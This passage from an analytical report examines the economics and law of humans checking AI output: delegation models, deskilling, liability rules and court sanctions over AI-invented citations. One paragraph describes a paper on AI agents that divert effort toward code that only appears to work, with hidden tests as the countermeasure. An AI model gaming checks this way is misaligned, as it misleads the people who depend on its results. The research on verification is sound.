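| 0.4 | No checking | 0.667 | 1.22 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | No checking | 0.667 | 1.22 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | Checking | 0.533 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| 0.98 | Checking | 0.503 | 1.09 | 1.08 |

At 0.98, the loss is unavoidable under developer liability. The user and the developer would earn more together if the user never checked, but he couldn't keep a promise not to, because each individual check would be worth making. Cheaper checking can have the same effect. With m at 0.8, reducing the cost of a check from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves only the outcome with checking, where joint surplus is 1.08. The cost must fall below about 0.18 for joint surplus to exceed its level without checking. A tool that makes checking only slightly easier could therefore reduce joint surplus, even though making it very easy would increase it.

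Under operator liability, better checking always helps (last column). The developer invests nothing in that case, so better checking can't reduce its investment.

A related paper, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), finds that firms can spend too much on verification as well as too little. In its model, firms choose how much AI capacity to use and how much to spend on verification, such as hidden tests that reduce the credit an AI agent gets for code that only appears to work. Without a common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. But welfare also rises if firms move some of their spending from AI capacity to verification, because useful output stays about the same and the agents divert less capacity from it. Extra verification can be worthwhile when it replaces some AI use, even if adding it without reducing AI use would be wasteful.

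### When a better checker hands over too much

Huang and colleagues hold the AI's accuracy constant in their model, so developers cannot respond to better checking by changing that accuracy. Better checking can still leave an employer worse off, because it changes how much work the employee gives to the AI.

The worker decides whether to do a task himself or hand it to the AI, and how carefully to check the result. If he finds an error, he redoes the task. His payoff is

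(gain from success × chance of success) − (loss from failure × chance of failure) − effort

The employer's payoff has the same form, with larger gains and losses and less weight on effort. When the worker hands over a task, the chance of success is

AI's success rate + (AI's error rate × share of errors caught × worker's success rate)

Huang and colleagues show that the worker always falls into one of three regimes: manual work, unchecked delegation or checked delegation. In the earlier numerical example, unchecked delegation lowers the worker's expected payoff from the outcome by 1.4. If the effort of doing the task himself is less than 1.4, he does it himself unless he checks well enough to make delegation worthwhile. If the effort is more than 1.4, he always delegates, and his checking ability determines only whether he checks.

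Delegation without checks can do the employer considerable harm. In one example, the task requires effort worth 2 from the worker. If he would catch fewer than about a quarter of the AI's errors even with full effort, checking isn't worth the effort to him, so he delegates without it. The chance of success then falls from 75 to 65 percent, and the employer's payoff falls from 6.9 to 4.9.

A better checker can reduce the employer's payoff when the task takes less effort. The next table applies Huang and colleagues' formulas to workers for whom the task takes effort worth 1. The workers differ only in the share of the AI's errors they would catch with full effort.

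| Errors caught with full effort | What the worker does | Errors he actually catches | Task succeeds | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | Does the task himself | – | 75.0% | 7.20 |
| 42% | Delegates and checks | 36% | 74.3% | 7.06 |
| 44% | Delegates and checks | 38% | 75.0% | 7.23 |
| 60% | Delegates and checks | 55% | 79.5% | 8.36 |

Between the top two rows, a one-point improvement in checking ability moves the worker from delegating no tasks to delegating all of them, because his payoff is linear in the share he delegates. His checking effort jumps from zero to about three quarters of the maximum, because he has nothing to check until he delegates.

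For the worker at 42 percent, delegation saves effort worth 0.11, but he loses 0.09 because the chance of success is slightly lower. The employer loses 0.17 from that lower chance and recovers only 0.03 from the saved effort. The employer's net loss is about 2 percent and disappears when the worker becomes a little better at checking, so it is hardly a reason to avoid training people to check. But it does show that a worker can be good enough at checking to want to delegate before he is good enough for the employer to want him to.

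Checking ability also determines whether a better AI helps. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 percent. The worker who would catch 41 percent of errors now delegates and checks, and the employer's payoff rises from 7.20 to 7.69. With a colleague who can't catch any errors, the payoff falls to 6.20, as in the earlier example. An employer therefore can't decide whether to upgrade from the AI's success rate alone. Huang and colleagues call this *verification amplification*, because access to AI increases the difference between good and bad checkers.

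They also find that training people to check is usually a cheaper way to reach a given standard than training them to do the task with less effort. This assumes that a unit of each ability costs the same to acquire, but the units are arbitrary, so an employer would have to know what each kind of training costs.

### One clinician's records

Huang and colleagues illustrated how their model could use real data with a dataset in which 33 clinicians diagnosed chest X-rays with and without AI. They used one clinician's results on 38 cases, which also produced the estimated 9 percent detection rate mentioned earlier. The clinician was right in 44.7 percent of cases when working alone and 39.5 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right in 36.8 percent. With the AI's help, the clinician's average time per case fell by about a third, from 172.5 to 116.8 in the dataset's units.

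They treat the work with AI as checked delegation. On that reading, checking raised the success rate from the AI's 36.8 percent to 39.5 percent. Redoing a task succeeds 44.7 percent of the time, so the clinician must have caught

(0.395 − 0.368) / [(1 − 0.368) × 0.447]

of the AI's errors, or 9.3 percent before rounding. Almost all the time spent with the AI, 106.7 of 116.8, would then have gone into checking. Assuming that the clinician chose this effort rationally, Huang and colleagues work out how much success must have been worth. They conclude that this clinician would do better to work without the AI, as long as that remained an option.

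The estimated detection rate depends on a single case, because 39.5 percent of 38 cases is 15 correct answers and 36.8 percent is 14. One more correct answer would have doubled the estimate to 19 percent, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero.

Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model. They chose the hospital's gains and losses themselves, and the model does not estimate the AI's causal effect or allow for learning. "Delegation" is also a poor description of this setting, because a radiologist who sees an AI's predictions still looks at the scan. A radiologist's error may have come from combining the AI's opinion badly with their own, rather than from overlooking the AI's mistakes.

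On the model's scale, the clinician's quality is 134. To reach 150, the clinician's checking ability would have to triple, unaided reading would have to become about a fifth faster, or the AI's success rate would have to rise to 43.2 percent. These figures illustrate the kind of question a hospital could use the model to explore, but they aren't a basis for deciding how to train its staff.

### How reliance can erode the ability to check

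All these models treat checking ability as fixed, but people can lose a skill that they don't use. Suppose the decision-maker in the running example starts with a detection rate of 0.8 and stops checking when the AI's reliability passes 0.894. After years without practice, his detection rate has fallen to 0.5. He begins to use the AI on less familiar cases, where its reliability is 0.85. With his old skill he would have checked those cases, and harm would have followed 0.45 percent of consultations. With his reduced skill, checking is worthwhile only when reliability is below 0.833, so he doesn't check, and harm follows 2.25 percent of consultations.

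*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models how a firm should maintain the skill of a worker who has to take over when an AI fails. The worker learns by engaging with the task, and loses skill when he leaves it to an AI that works. If the AI never works, he has little useful output to learn from. If it never fails, he gets little practice at taking over. The most he can learn in one period is therefore proportional to

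AI's success rate × AI's failure rate

The AI's failure rate multiplied by its success rate is 0.25 when it fails half the time, 0.09 when it fails one time in ten and about 0.01 when it fails one time in a hundred. Engagement slows today's work but makes the worker more skilled and better paid in future. An employer may hesitate to pay for it if the worker can take the skill to a competitor.

A simpler formula comes from Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*. To keep his skill constant, a professional must engage with at least this share of cases:

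forgetting rate / (forgetting rate + learning rate × AI's failure rate)

Bauer puts the share of cases that people must engage with at 75 percent in software development, where he assumes the AI fails 30 percent of the time, and at 92 percent in radiology, where he assumes it fails 10 percent of the time. He calls this the *reliability paradox*, in which a better AI requires more human engagement because people learn only when it fails. If people learned and forgot at equal rates, an AI that failed one time in a hundred would require engagement with 99 percent of cases, so it would save almost no work.

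The paradox assumes that professionals learn nothing by working through cases the AI got right. If they learned as much from each of these cases as from a failure, the formula would no longer depend on the AI's failure rate. With equal rates of learning and forgetting, working through half the cases would then be enough, however reliable the AI became. Bauer's percentages are also calculated from assumed values rather than measurements of how fast radiologists or programmers forget.

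Some models predict that human capability will collapse suddenly instead of declining gradually. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model people who delegate more as AI improves and forget what they don't practise. The collapse comes once the AI passes about 0.85 on the model's scale. In their simulations, requiring people to practise 20 percent of the time preserves 92 percent more capability than the baseline, and periodic AI failures improve capability 2.7-fold. They report a close fit to results from PISA, the international tests of fifteen-year-olds, in 15 countries. But national school results are weak evidence about whether a doctor can still spot an AI's mistake, and the exact threshold deserves little confidence.

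The best-known evidence from professional work comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

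The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the AI may not have caused it. The study had no randomised comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could also explain the result. Bauer notes that the paper carries a correction and that other researchers have contested the claim that the AI caused the fall. Prospective studies, such as the trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), can better separate these explanations. The Polish study also measured how well doctors find adenomas without AI, and noticing what an AI has missed is a related but different skill.

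If the effect is real, it contradicts the assumption in *Managing the Human Fallback* that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill. These doctors had each performed more than two thousand colonoscopies, so experience alone may not protect people from losing skill. The doctors' patients and employers might not notice the decline. Bauer points out that good output no longer shows that a professional could catch the AI's mistakes, because the AI makes everyone's output look good.

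A profession can also lose checking ability because it trains fewer people. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that experts acquire their judgement through routine work early in their careers. If AI takes over that work, fewer people will be able to check it in future, a problem they call the *Missing Junior Loop*. They also describe a *Codifier's Curse*, in which senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. A law firm that stops hiring juniors saves their salaries immediately, but the shortage of partners who can spot a bad argument appears years later and affects other firms too. This argument is theoretical and assumes that juniors can't acquire the same judgement in another way. Catalini and colleagues suggest that practice on AI-generated exercises could speed up training.

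### When checking teaches

Working with AI can also build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of doctors trained with AI detection and doctors trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors did better on measures of quality. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences could explain the result. But the result is compatible with that of the Polish study, because a beginner may learn what an adenoma looks like from an AI that points it out, while an expert who already knows may start to search less carefully.

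Trattner (2026) proposes in *Verification Learning Theory* that learning comes from the act of checking. In the setting he considers, people see an AI's verdict on whether evidence supports a claim, give their own, and then hear the right answer explained by an independent source. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, and the only evidence is a trial on trained athletes. Someone who asks whether the trial studied the right people practises a rule that also works on other claims, while someone who copies the AI's verdict learns at most one answer.

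In his model, every genuine check strengthens a person's memory of the rule, even if they reach the wrong conclusion. Reading the explanation without checking strengthens it much less. People check less when they think the AI is reliable, so they may learn less from an AI that is always right than from one that sometimes errs. This advantage disappears if the task can't be completed without a check, because everyone then gets the same practice. In this theory, the AI's failures matter only because they prompt people to check, whereas in Bauer's formula people learn from the failures themselves.

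Trattner simulated people who practised on 24 claims and took a test without AI 90 days later.

| AI during practice | Share of claims checked | Gain in later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, and people know it | 16% | – |
| Always right, but people believe it sometimes errs | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Sometimes errs, and people know it | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Always right, but the task requires a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

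These figures follow from the model's assumptions, and Trattner states that they are not evidence that people learn this way. He had not yet tested the theory on people, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. The second row also shows why a warning alone is a weak remedy. Suppose people hear that an AI is right 80 percent of the time and give that statement as much weight as ten verdicts from their own experience. In the model, 20 correct verdicts in a row then raise their estimate of the AI's reliability to 93 percent, so they check less and less.

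Experiments support part of the idea. In a randomised experiment that Trattner cites, Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than students who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. In experiments by Gajos and Mamykina on judging the nutrients in meals, people learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they made their own choice and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together, they learned no more than people who were told only whether they had been right. These results suggest that people learn more when they have to do some of the thinking, although none of the experiments tested professionals looking for an AI's errors.

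Trattner's theory applies only when the checker gets a correct explanation after each case, and many professionals never do. A lawyer who looks up a citation finds out within minutes whether the case exists and what it decided, so a year of checking should make her better at it. A radiologist who accepts an AI's reading of a healthy-looking scan may not hear about the patient again. She could check carefully for years without learning which of her checks failed, unless the hospital followed up with the patients and showed her the results.

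## What happens when the law requires or rewards checking?

A hospital can help its radiologists check better by showing them their results. A legislature's tools are less precise. It can require professionals to check what an AI tells them, or it can exempt those who check from paying for the harm. De Chiara and colleagues model the second approach, which they call *conditional developer liability*. A professional who follows the AI without checking it must compensate the victim. If the professional checked it and harm still occurs, the developer pays.

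The rule gives both parties a reason to take care. The professional checks the output to avoid liability, and the developer has a reason to make fewer errors because it pays for those that a check misses.

### Why professionals would check too much

A check is worth more to the professional under this rule than it is to everyone together. It exposes some unsound outputs, which benefits everyone, but it also moves the bill for the remaining ones to the developer, which benefits only him. He therefore goes on checking until the AI's reliability reaches

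[m(qd − V) + qH − k] / [m(qd − V) + qH − k + 2(1 − q)k]

This is higher than the limit under operator liability. The lower end of the checking range is the same as under ordinary developer liability, because a user who checks risks only his reputation under either rule. The table applies the formulas to the running example (V = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2). It assumes the user loses his protection if he finds a fault and goes ahead anyway.

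| Who compensates the victim | Checking range when d = 4 | Checking range when d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.136 to 0.894 | 0.253 to 0.957 |
| The developer, whether or not the user checked | Never checks | 0.101 to 0.833 |
| The developer, but only if the user checked | 0 to 0.927 | 0.101 to 0.964 |

If d is a real loss to society, the top row shows the efficient amount of checking. Checking more than that does little damage when reliability is high. At a reliability of 0.92, a user with a d of 4 spends 0.14 per consultation on checks that are worth 0.10 to society. The excess is more serious when reliability is low. The same user would pay up to 0.18 to consult an AI that only tosses coins, because one in five of its baseless recommendations would pass his check and he could then take the risk at the developer's expense. But the developer would owe 0.60 in compensation, so it would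 refuse to sell him such an AI at that price.

### What a court has to find out

To apply the rule, a court must be able to establish that a check took place, and perhaps also what it found. With a d of 4, a user still gains 2.8 on average by acting on a recommendation he knows is baseless, as long as the developer pays the victim, so if he can hide what he found, checking won't change what he does.

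A strong reputation removes this difficulty. Once d exceeds V/q (about 13.3 in the example), he voluntarily drops the risky action when he finds a fault, so the court only needs proof that he checked.

The next table shows joint surplus for the user with a d of 4, again after full compensation for victims. It uses the same investment cost as the earlier comparison of operator and developer liability.

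| Baseline (p0) | Operator liability | Developer liability | Conditional, if the court can see what the check found | Conditional, if the court can see only that he checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 2.04 | 2.19 | 2.10 | 2.05 |

At a baseline of 0.5, conditional liability is the best rule in the table if the court can see the result of the check, with a 1.4 percent chance of harm, and the worst if it can't, with a 5.5 percent chance. At a baseline of 0.8, ordinary developer liability does better than either version because it gives the developer the full incentive to invest without leading the user to make unnecessary checks. When the baseline is so high that nobody would check even to gain the protection, conditional liability leaves the user liable and the developer invests nothing, just as under operator liability.

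De Chiara and colleagues conclude that, with this third rule available, operator liability is the best choice in far fewer cases. It can be the best of the three only if checking is efficient, the baseline lies within the operator's checking range, his reputational loss is below V/q, and a court can't establish what his check found. They add that these conditions may often hold. It is difficult to prove what someone found when he reviewed an AI's output months ago, and the litigation could cost more than the rule is worth.

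The model treats the detection rate as fixed, so it leaves out what would happen if the user could choose how hard to look. With a d of 4, every fault he finds deprives him of an expected gain of 2.8, so he would choose the least thorough check that a court accepts. Complete and honest notes wouldn't reveal this, since they would record that he had looked and found nothing. With a d of 20, each fault he finds saves him 2, so he would want to look properly.

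### Checks that only shift liability

The waste is easiest to see in a low-risk activity, which a professional would undertake even without advice. Checking a favourable recommendation can't change his decision, so it is never socially worthwhile.

Under conditional developer liability he may make one anyway. If harm follows a favourable recommendation, the recommendation must have been unsound. A check would have exposed it with probability m, in which case he pays the victim himself, and missed it with probability 1 − m, in which case the developer pays. De Chiara and colleagues show that he gains from checking when

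H > k / [(1 − m) × Pr(bad circumstances, given a favourable recommendation)]

Under this condition, a lower detection rate perversely makes someone more likely to check, because he is less likely to find a fault that would end his protection.

If q is 0.1 and the AI's reliability is 0.5, with the other values unchanged, the chance of bad circumstances after a favourable recommendation is 3.6 percent.

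| Detection rate (m) | He checks if H exceeds | Compensation a check saves him when H = 20 | Does he check, at a cost of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 28 | 0.14 | No |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 7 | 0.57 | Yes |

A check like this can be called a *formal check*. It protects the checker from liability but not the victim from harm. The checker may still read the whole output and truthfully sign a statement that he did. The check is formal because nothing he could find would change what he does next, or because he has no real chance of finding anything.

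### European law

No legal system has adopted conditional developer liability in this pure form, but several laws contain parts of it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

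Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The list includes AI that helps judges research the law, but not a chatbot that a lawyer consults for a client, so the Act's oversight rules would not have applied to a case like *Mata*.

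The AI Act also doesn't say who compensates victims. The revised Product Liability Directive covers this. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products sold from then on. It treats software and AI systems as products and makes their producers strictly liable, so a victim need not show that the developer was careless. The victim must still show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a single hallucination may not be enough. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, courts must presume that a defect caused the harm if the AI's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

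The directive is closer to ordinary developer liability than to conditional liability. If a defective AI and a careless doctor together injure a patient, the developer owes the patient full compensation, although national law may let the developer recover some of the money from the doctor. But the directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, not purely financial losses, so a client who loses a lawsuit because of a precedent invented by an AI would have to sue his lawyer.

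The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which, according to De Chiara and colleagues, would have presumed that AI operators were at fault for a broad range of damage. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so whether a professional who relied on AI must pay damages still depends on each country's own rules on fault.

### American negligence law

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence must generally show that the doctor took less care than a competent colleague would have. Using AI does not change that test, and following the AI is not in itself a defence. It is less clear how much checking a competent colleague would do.

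Htin applies the *Learned Hand formula*, named after the judge who proposed it. Under this formula, a person is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. For a check, B is the effort k, and P × L is the harm it would prevent on average.

A court applying the formula can require too much checking if it counts only effort and harm. In the running example with a d of 4, a check at a reliability of 0.9 takes 0.2 in effort and prevents 0.35 of harm to the patient, so a surgeon who skips it looks negligent. But a surgeon who finds a fault also cancels the operation, which would often have gone well. The operations he cancels would have been worth 0.24 to him on average. With that loss included, the check isn't quite worth making, even after adding the 0.07 it saves him in reputation. A court that overlooked the cancelled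 operations would require checks until the AI's reliability reached 0.943 instead of 0.894.

Courts are also bad at estimating these quantities after an accident. Htin warns that they tend to infer from the harm that someone should have prevented it. When ordinary machinery fails, an expert can often trace the failure to a part, such as a sheared bolt, and say whether a careful person would have noticed the problem. When a neural network fails, its developers may be unable to explain why, so the court has little evidence except the outcome.

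American law is less settled on whether victims can sue the developer. De Chiara and colleagues say it is unclear whether Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what others post, also covers text that an AI composes from such material. If the professional took reasonable care and the developer isn't liable, the victim receives nothing. This negligence rule protects the professional as much as conditional developer liability does, but doesn't make the developer liable in the professional's place.

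Lawyers have an explicit duty to check. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, the amount of verification depends on the tool and the task, according to Vaquill. Courts have been stricter about citations. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports a case in which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that a lawyer should have personally "read and verified" every citation in a filing, whatever its source. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

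A rule that lawyers must certify they have checked their citations is easier to enforce than a duty to check a diagnosis. Anyone can look up a cited case to see whether it exists, so a judge can catch a false certificate without investigating how the lawyer worked. But it is much harder to show that a lawyer misread a real case because he trusted an AI's summary of it.

### What happens to lawyers who do not check

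Charlotin's database gives the best picture of what courts do in practice. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 American entries in it that involved a lawyer: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025, 361 from 2026 and one without a date. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) put the number of British cases at 100 in late October, including suspected ones.

The database records no payment by most of the American lawyers. Only 158 entries show a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. The largest amount was $110,204, in an Oregon case. The amounts include the opponent's legal fees as well as fines, and some entries record only a warning.

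A rough calculation shows why such amounts may not be enough. Suppose a lawyer who values his time at $300 an hour needs 40 minutes to confirm that forty citations exist. Suppose also that one AI-drafted brief in ten contains an invented case and that courts notice half of them. Skipping the check saves him $200, and he is caught one time in twenty, so checking is worthwhile only if being caught costs him at least $4,000 on average. The typical payment is less than that, so the rest has to come from lost clients, suspension and embarrassment.

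Those losses have been severe for some lawyers. A federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience announced his resignation in March 2026 after filing an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations, according to the National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*. The same article describes a New York case in which a lawyer kept citing invented cases despite repeated warnings, even in his reply to the court's order to explain himself. The judge entered judgment against his client without a trial, so the heaviest loss fell on the client, who had no chance to check the filings.

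Courts also penalize lawyers for dishonesty, not only for failing to check. In *Mata*, the judge based his finding of bad faith on the lawyers' deliberate avoidance of the truth and their false statements. A Colorado lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days, after he discovered the fake citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. Vaquill concludes that what lawyers say once someone finds the problem affects the penalty. A lawyer who expects to confess promptly therefore has less to fear from skipping the check than these cases suggest.

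Courts disagree about people who sign work that others prepared. A judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000, although only one had used ChatGPT and the other three had merely signed without checking, as Straight Arrow News reports. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but sanctioned only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Sparing him seems fair, since he had little time to check, but out-of-town firms can learn from the decision that sending a filing late weakens the local lawyer's check.

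Some lawyers have tried to meet their duty to check AI output by using AI again. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk spotted fabricated quotations in a first draft written by Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

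Judges also issue orders containing AI errors. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit removed a Mississippi judge from a case after his clerk had used AI to draft an order. The order cited a decision that did not exist and attributed statements to fictitious people. The judge called the errors clerical, but the appeals court held that an observer might doubt his impartiality.

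It is hard to tell whether sanctions have made lawyers check more. American cases kept rising while judges were imposing sanctions, but so did the use of AI and the attention that judges and opponents pay to citations. The worldwide fall in new cases in mid-2026 could reflect more careful lawyers, AI that invents fewer citations, or both.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who missed something

A malpractice claim may reach a jury, whose members cannot look up the right answer in a database. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a fictional radiologist whom a patient was suing over a missed finding. The finding was a brain bleed for 652 participants and lung cancer for 682. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI, then asked whether the radiologist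 had met his duty of care.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong in 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

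Overriding the AI when it was right made the radiologist look worse, by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. Agreeing with the AI when it was wrong did not clearly protect him, since the differences from the version without AI were small enough to be due to chance. Telling participants the AI's error rate helped him considerably in the bleed case, but the effects in the cancer case were not statistically significant.

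This supports McLaughlin and Spiess's assumption that people suffer an extra loss when they go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. A radiologist who knows how jurors reason has an incentive to report whatever the AI flags, even if she thinks it is a false alarm. This experiment could not measure the resulting scans and biopsies, because in every version the radiologist had missed something real.

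The treatment the AI recommends also matters. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. Accepting advice to give standard care helped the doctor. Giving standard care after rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect him as much. In both experiments, participants read short stories and answered individually. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, which may weaken or strengthen these reactions.

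### How colleagues and patients judge

Using AI can also lower a clinician's standing with peers, even without a mistake or lawsuit. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 practising clinicians rated a fictional doctor's clinical skill on a seven-point scale. The doctor scored 5.93 when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when he reached his own view and used generative AI to verify it, and 3.79 when he relied on generative AI as his main aid to a decision.

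The doctor regained more than half of the lost esteem when he formed his own view first. But in that version the AI was checking the doctor, which is the reverse of the safeguard discussed here. The experiment doesn't show whether colleagues would respect a doctor who let the AI go first and then examined its answer carefully.

Patients react similarly, but more mildly. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors, some of which mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated those doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. Competence ratings were roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale, and they were lower even when the doctor used AI only for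 paperwork.

These reactions penalize professionals for admitting that they use AI. They may discourage professionals from using an unreliable AI, which would be useful, but they also give those who do use it a reason to hide it. A rule that rewards documented checks would then work badly, because professionals who hide their use of AI can't document that they checked its output.

### Why decision-makers avoid AI

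Interviews suggest that professionals notice these pressures. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is based on 16 interviews with people who had worked in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector or had studied such work closely. The interviewees said that possible lawsuits, the loss of a licence and damage to their credibility were reasons for caution. One said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Another said that judges might hesitate to rely on AI because a wrong decision could hurt them politically at the next election.

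Uncertainty about who would pay, and not only the amount, seems to deter people. One interviewee said that in a hospital the AI, the company, the programmer, the health system or the doctor could be liable. Another, thinking of clinicians' expensive malpractice insurance, did not want an AI to tell her what to do unless someone would "take the liability away". Some vendors offer to compensate law firms for losses caused by the vendors' chatbots, but an interviewee pointed out that the client still holds the lawyer solely responsible.

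The study also describes a public health worker who was happy to ask an AI for spreadsheet formulas because they are easy to check: a wrong one fails when she types it in. Interviewees from medicine were more sceptical of tools that search a patient's history, but for other reasons. One said it was unclear what AI models add and whether there is a consensus that they are safe. The study interviewed only sixteen people, two of them from law, so it can't show how common any of these attitudes is. Professionals may also find it easier to tell an interviewer that they fear liability than that they dislike learning a new program.

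### Blame without control

All these rules and reactions assume that the person responsible for the decision could have made a better one. Htin argues that this is often false. He cites a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot through a simulated fire, although they had seen it malfunction earlier, and the 2021 crash of a Sriwijaya Air flight in Indonesia, whose pilots did not monitor their engine instruments for several minutes while an automatic throttle malfunctioned. And a hospital may buy an AI because it detects patterns that no doctor can see, so a doctor who is required to verify its findings cannot do so.

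Critics call the human in such a system a *moral crumple zone* because that person absorbs the blame for a failure and shields others from it, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin regards the driver's inattention as the predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that nearly always works.

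Removing a person's real choices also weakens their own sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a support system left six, four, two or one of them available, greying out any others. Participants could also reject all the available actions. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced a failure.

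People with one option felt less responsible for the outcome than those with more, and less able to influence or understand it. People with two options felt as responsible as those with six. The formal right to refuse made little difference, and people with one option used it in only about 3 percent of their decisions. They did not hold the system's developer more responsible than the other groups did.

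The usual reply is that someone has to be responsible, because people with nothing to lose stop taking care. The models in this report support that argument, but the drone experiment offers no direct evidence for it. Participants with only one option made the best decisions because the system had removed the wrong options, and nobody measured whether participants who felt responsible looked more carefully. The crashes were also simulated, and participants lost nothing from them.

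The main model shows when the reply holds. If the user in the running example had a d of 4 and a detection rate of 0.1, he would never check under any of the unconditional rules, so making him liable would not make him check. It would still affect whether he used the AI. If he were liable, he would ignore the AI until its reliability reached 0.364, but if he paid no compensation, he would follow it even if it were no better than a coin toss. Responsibility can therefore make people careful about which AI they rely on, even if they can't find its errors, but only if they are free to decline it. A surgeon in private practice is free to do so, but a safety driver, or a social worker whose agency requires her to consult a risk score, is not. Blaming either of them changes only who suffers when the system fails.

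Htin would therefore place duties on the people who design the work. Organisations that use AI would be negligent if they put someone in charge of it without a suitable interface and training in how the system fails. For example, a court might have to make judges write down their reasons before they see a risk score. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they could show they had followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks. He argues that a developer can make its system easier to oversee for much less than it would cost every user to compensate for an opaque one.

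The proposal puts responsibility on those who have more control, but courts would judge developers mainly by their procedures. Texas already gives legal protection to developers who comply with the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or with similar standards. A developer could follow every step of such a framework and still sell a model that invents clinical studies. Unless the court also looks at how often the model errs, the developer's completed assessments may be another check in form only.
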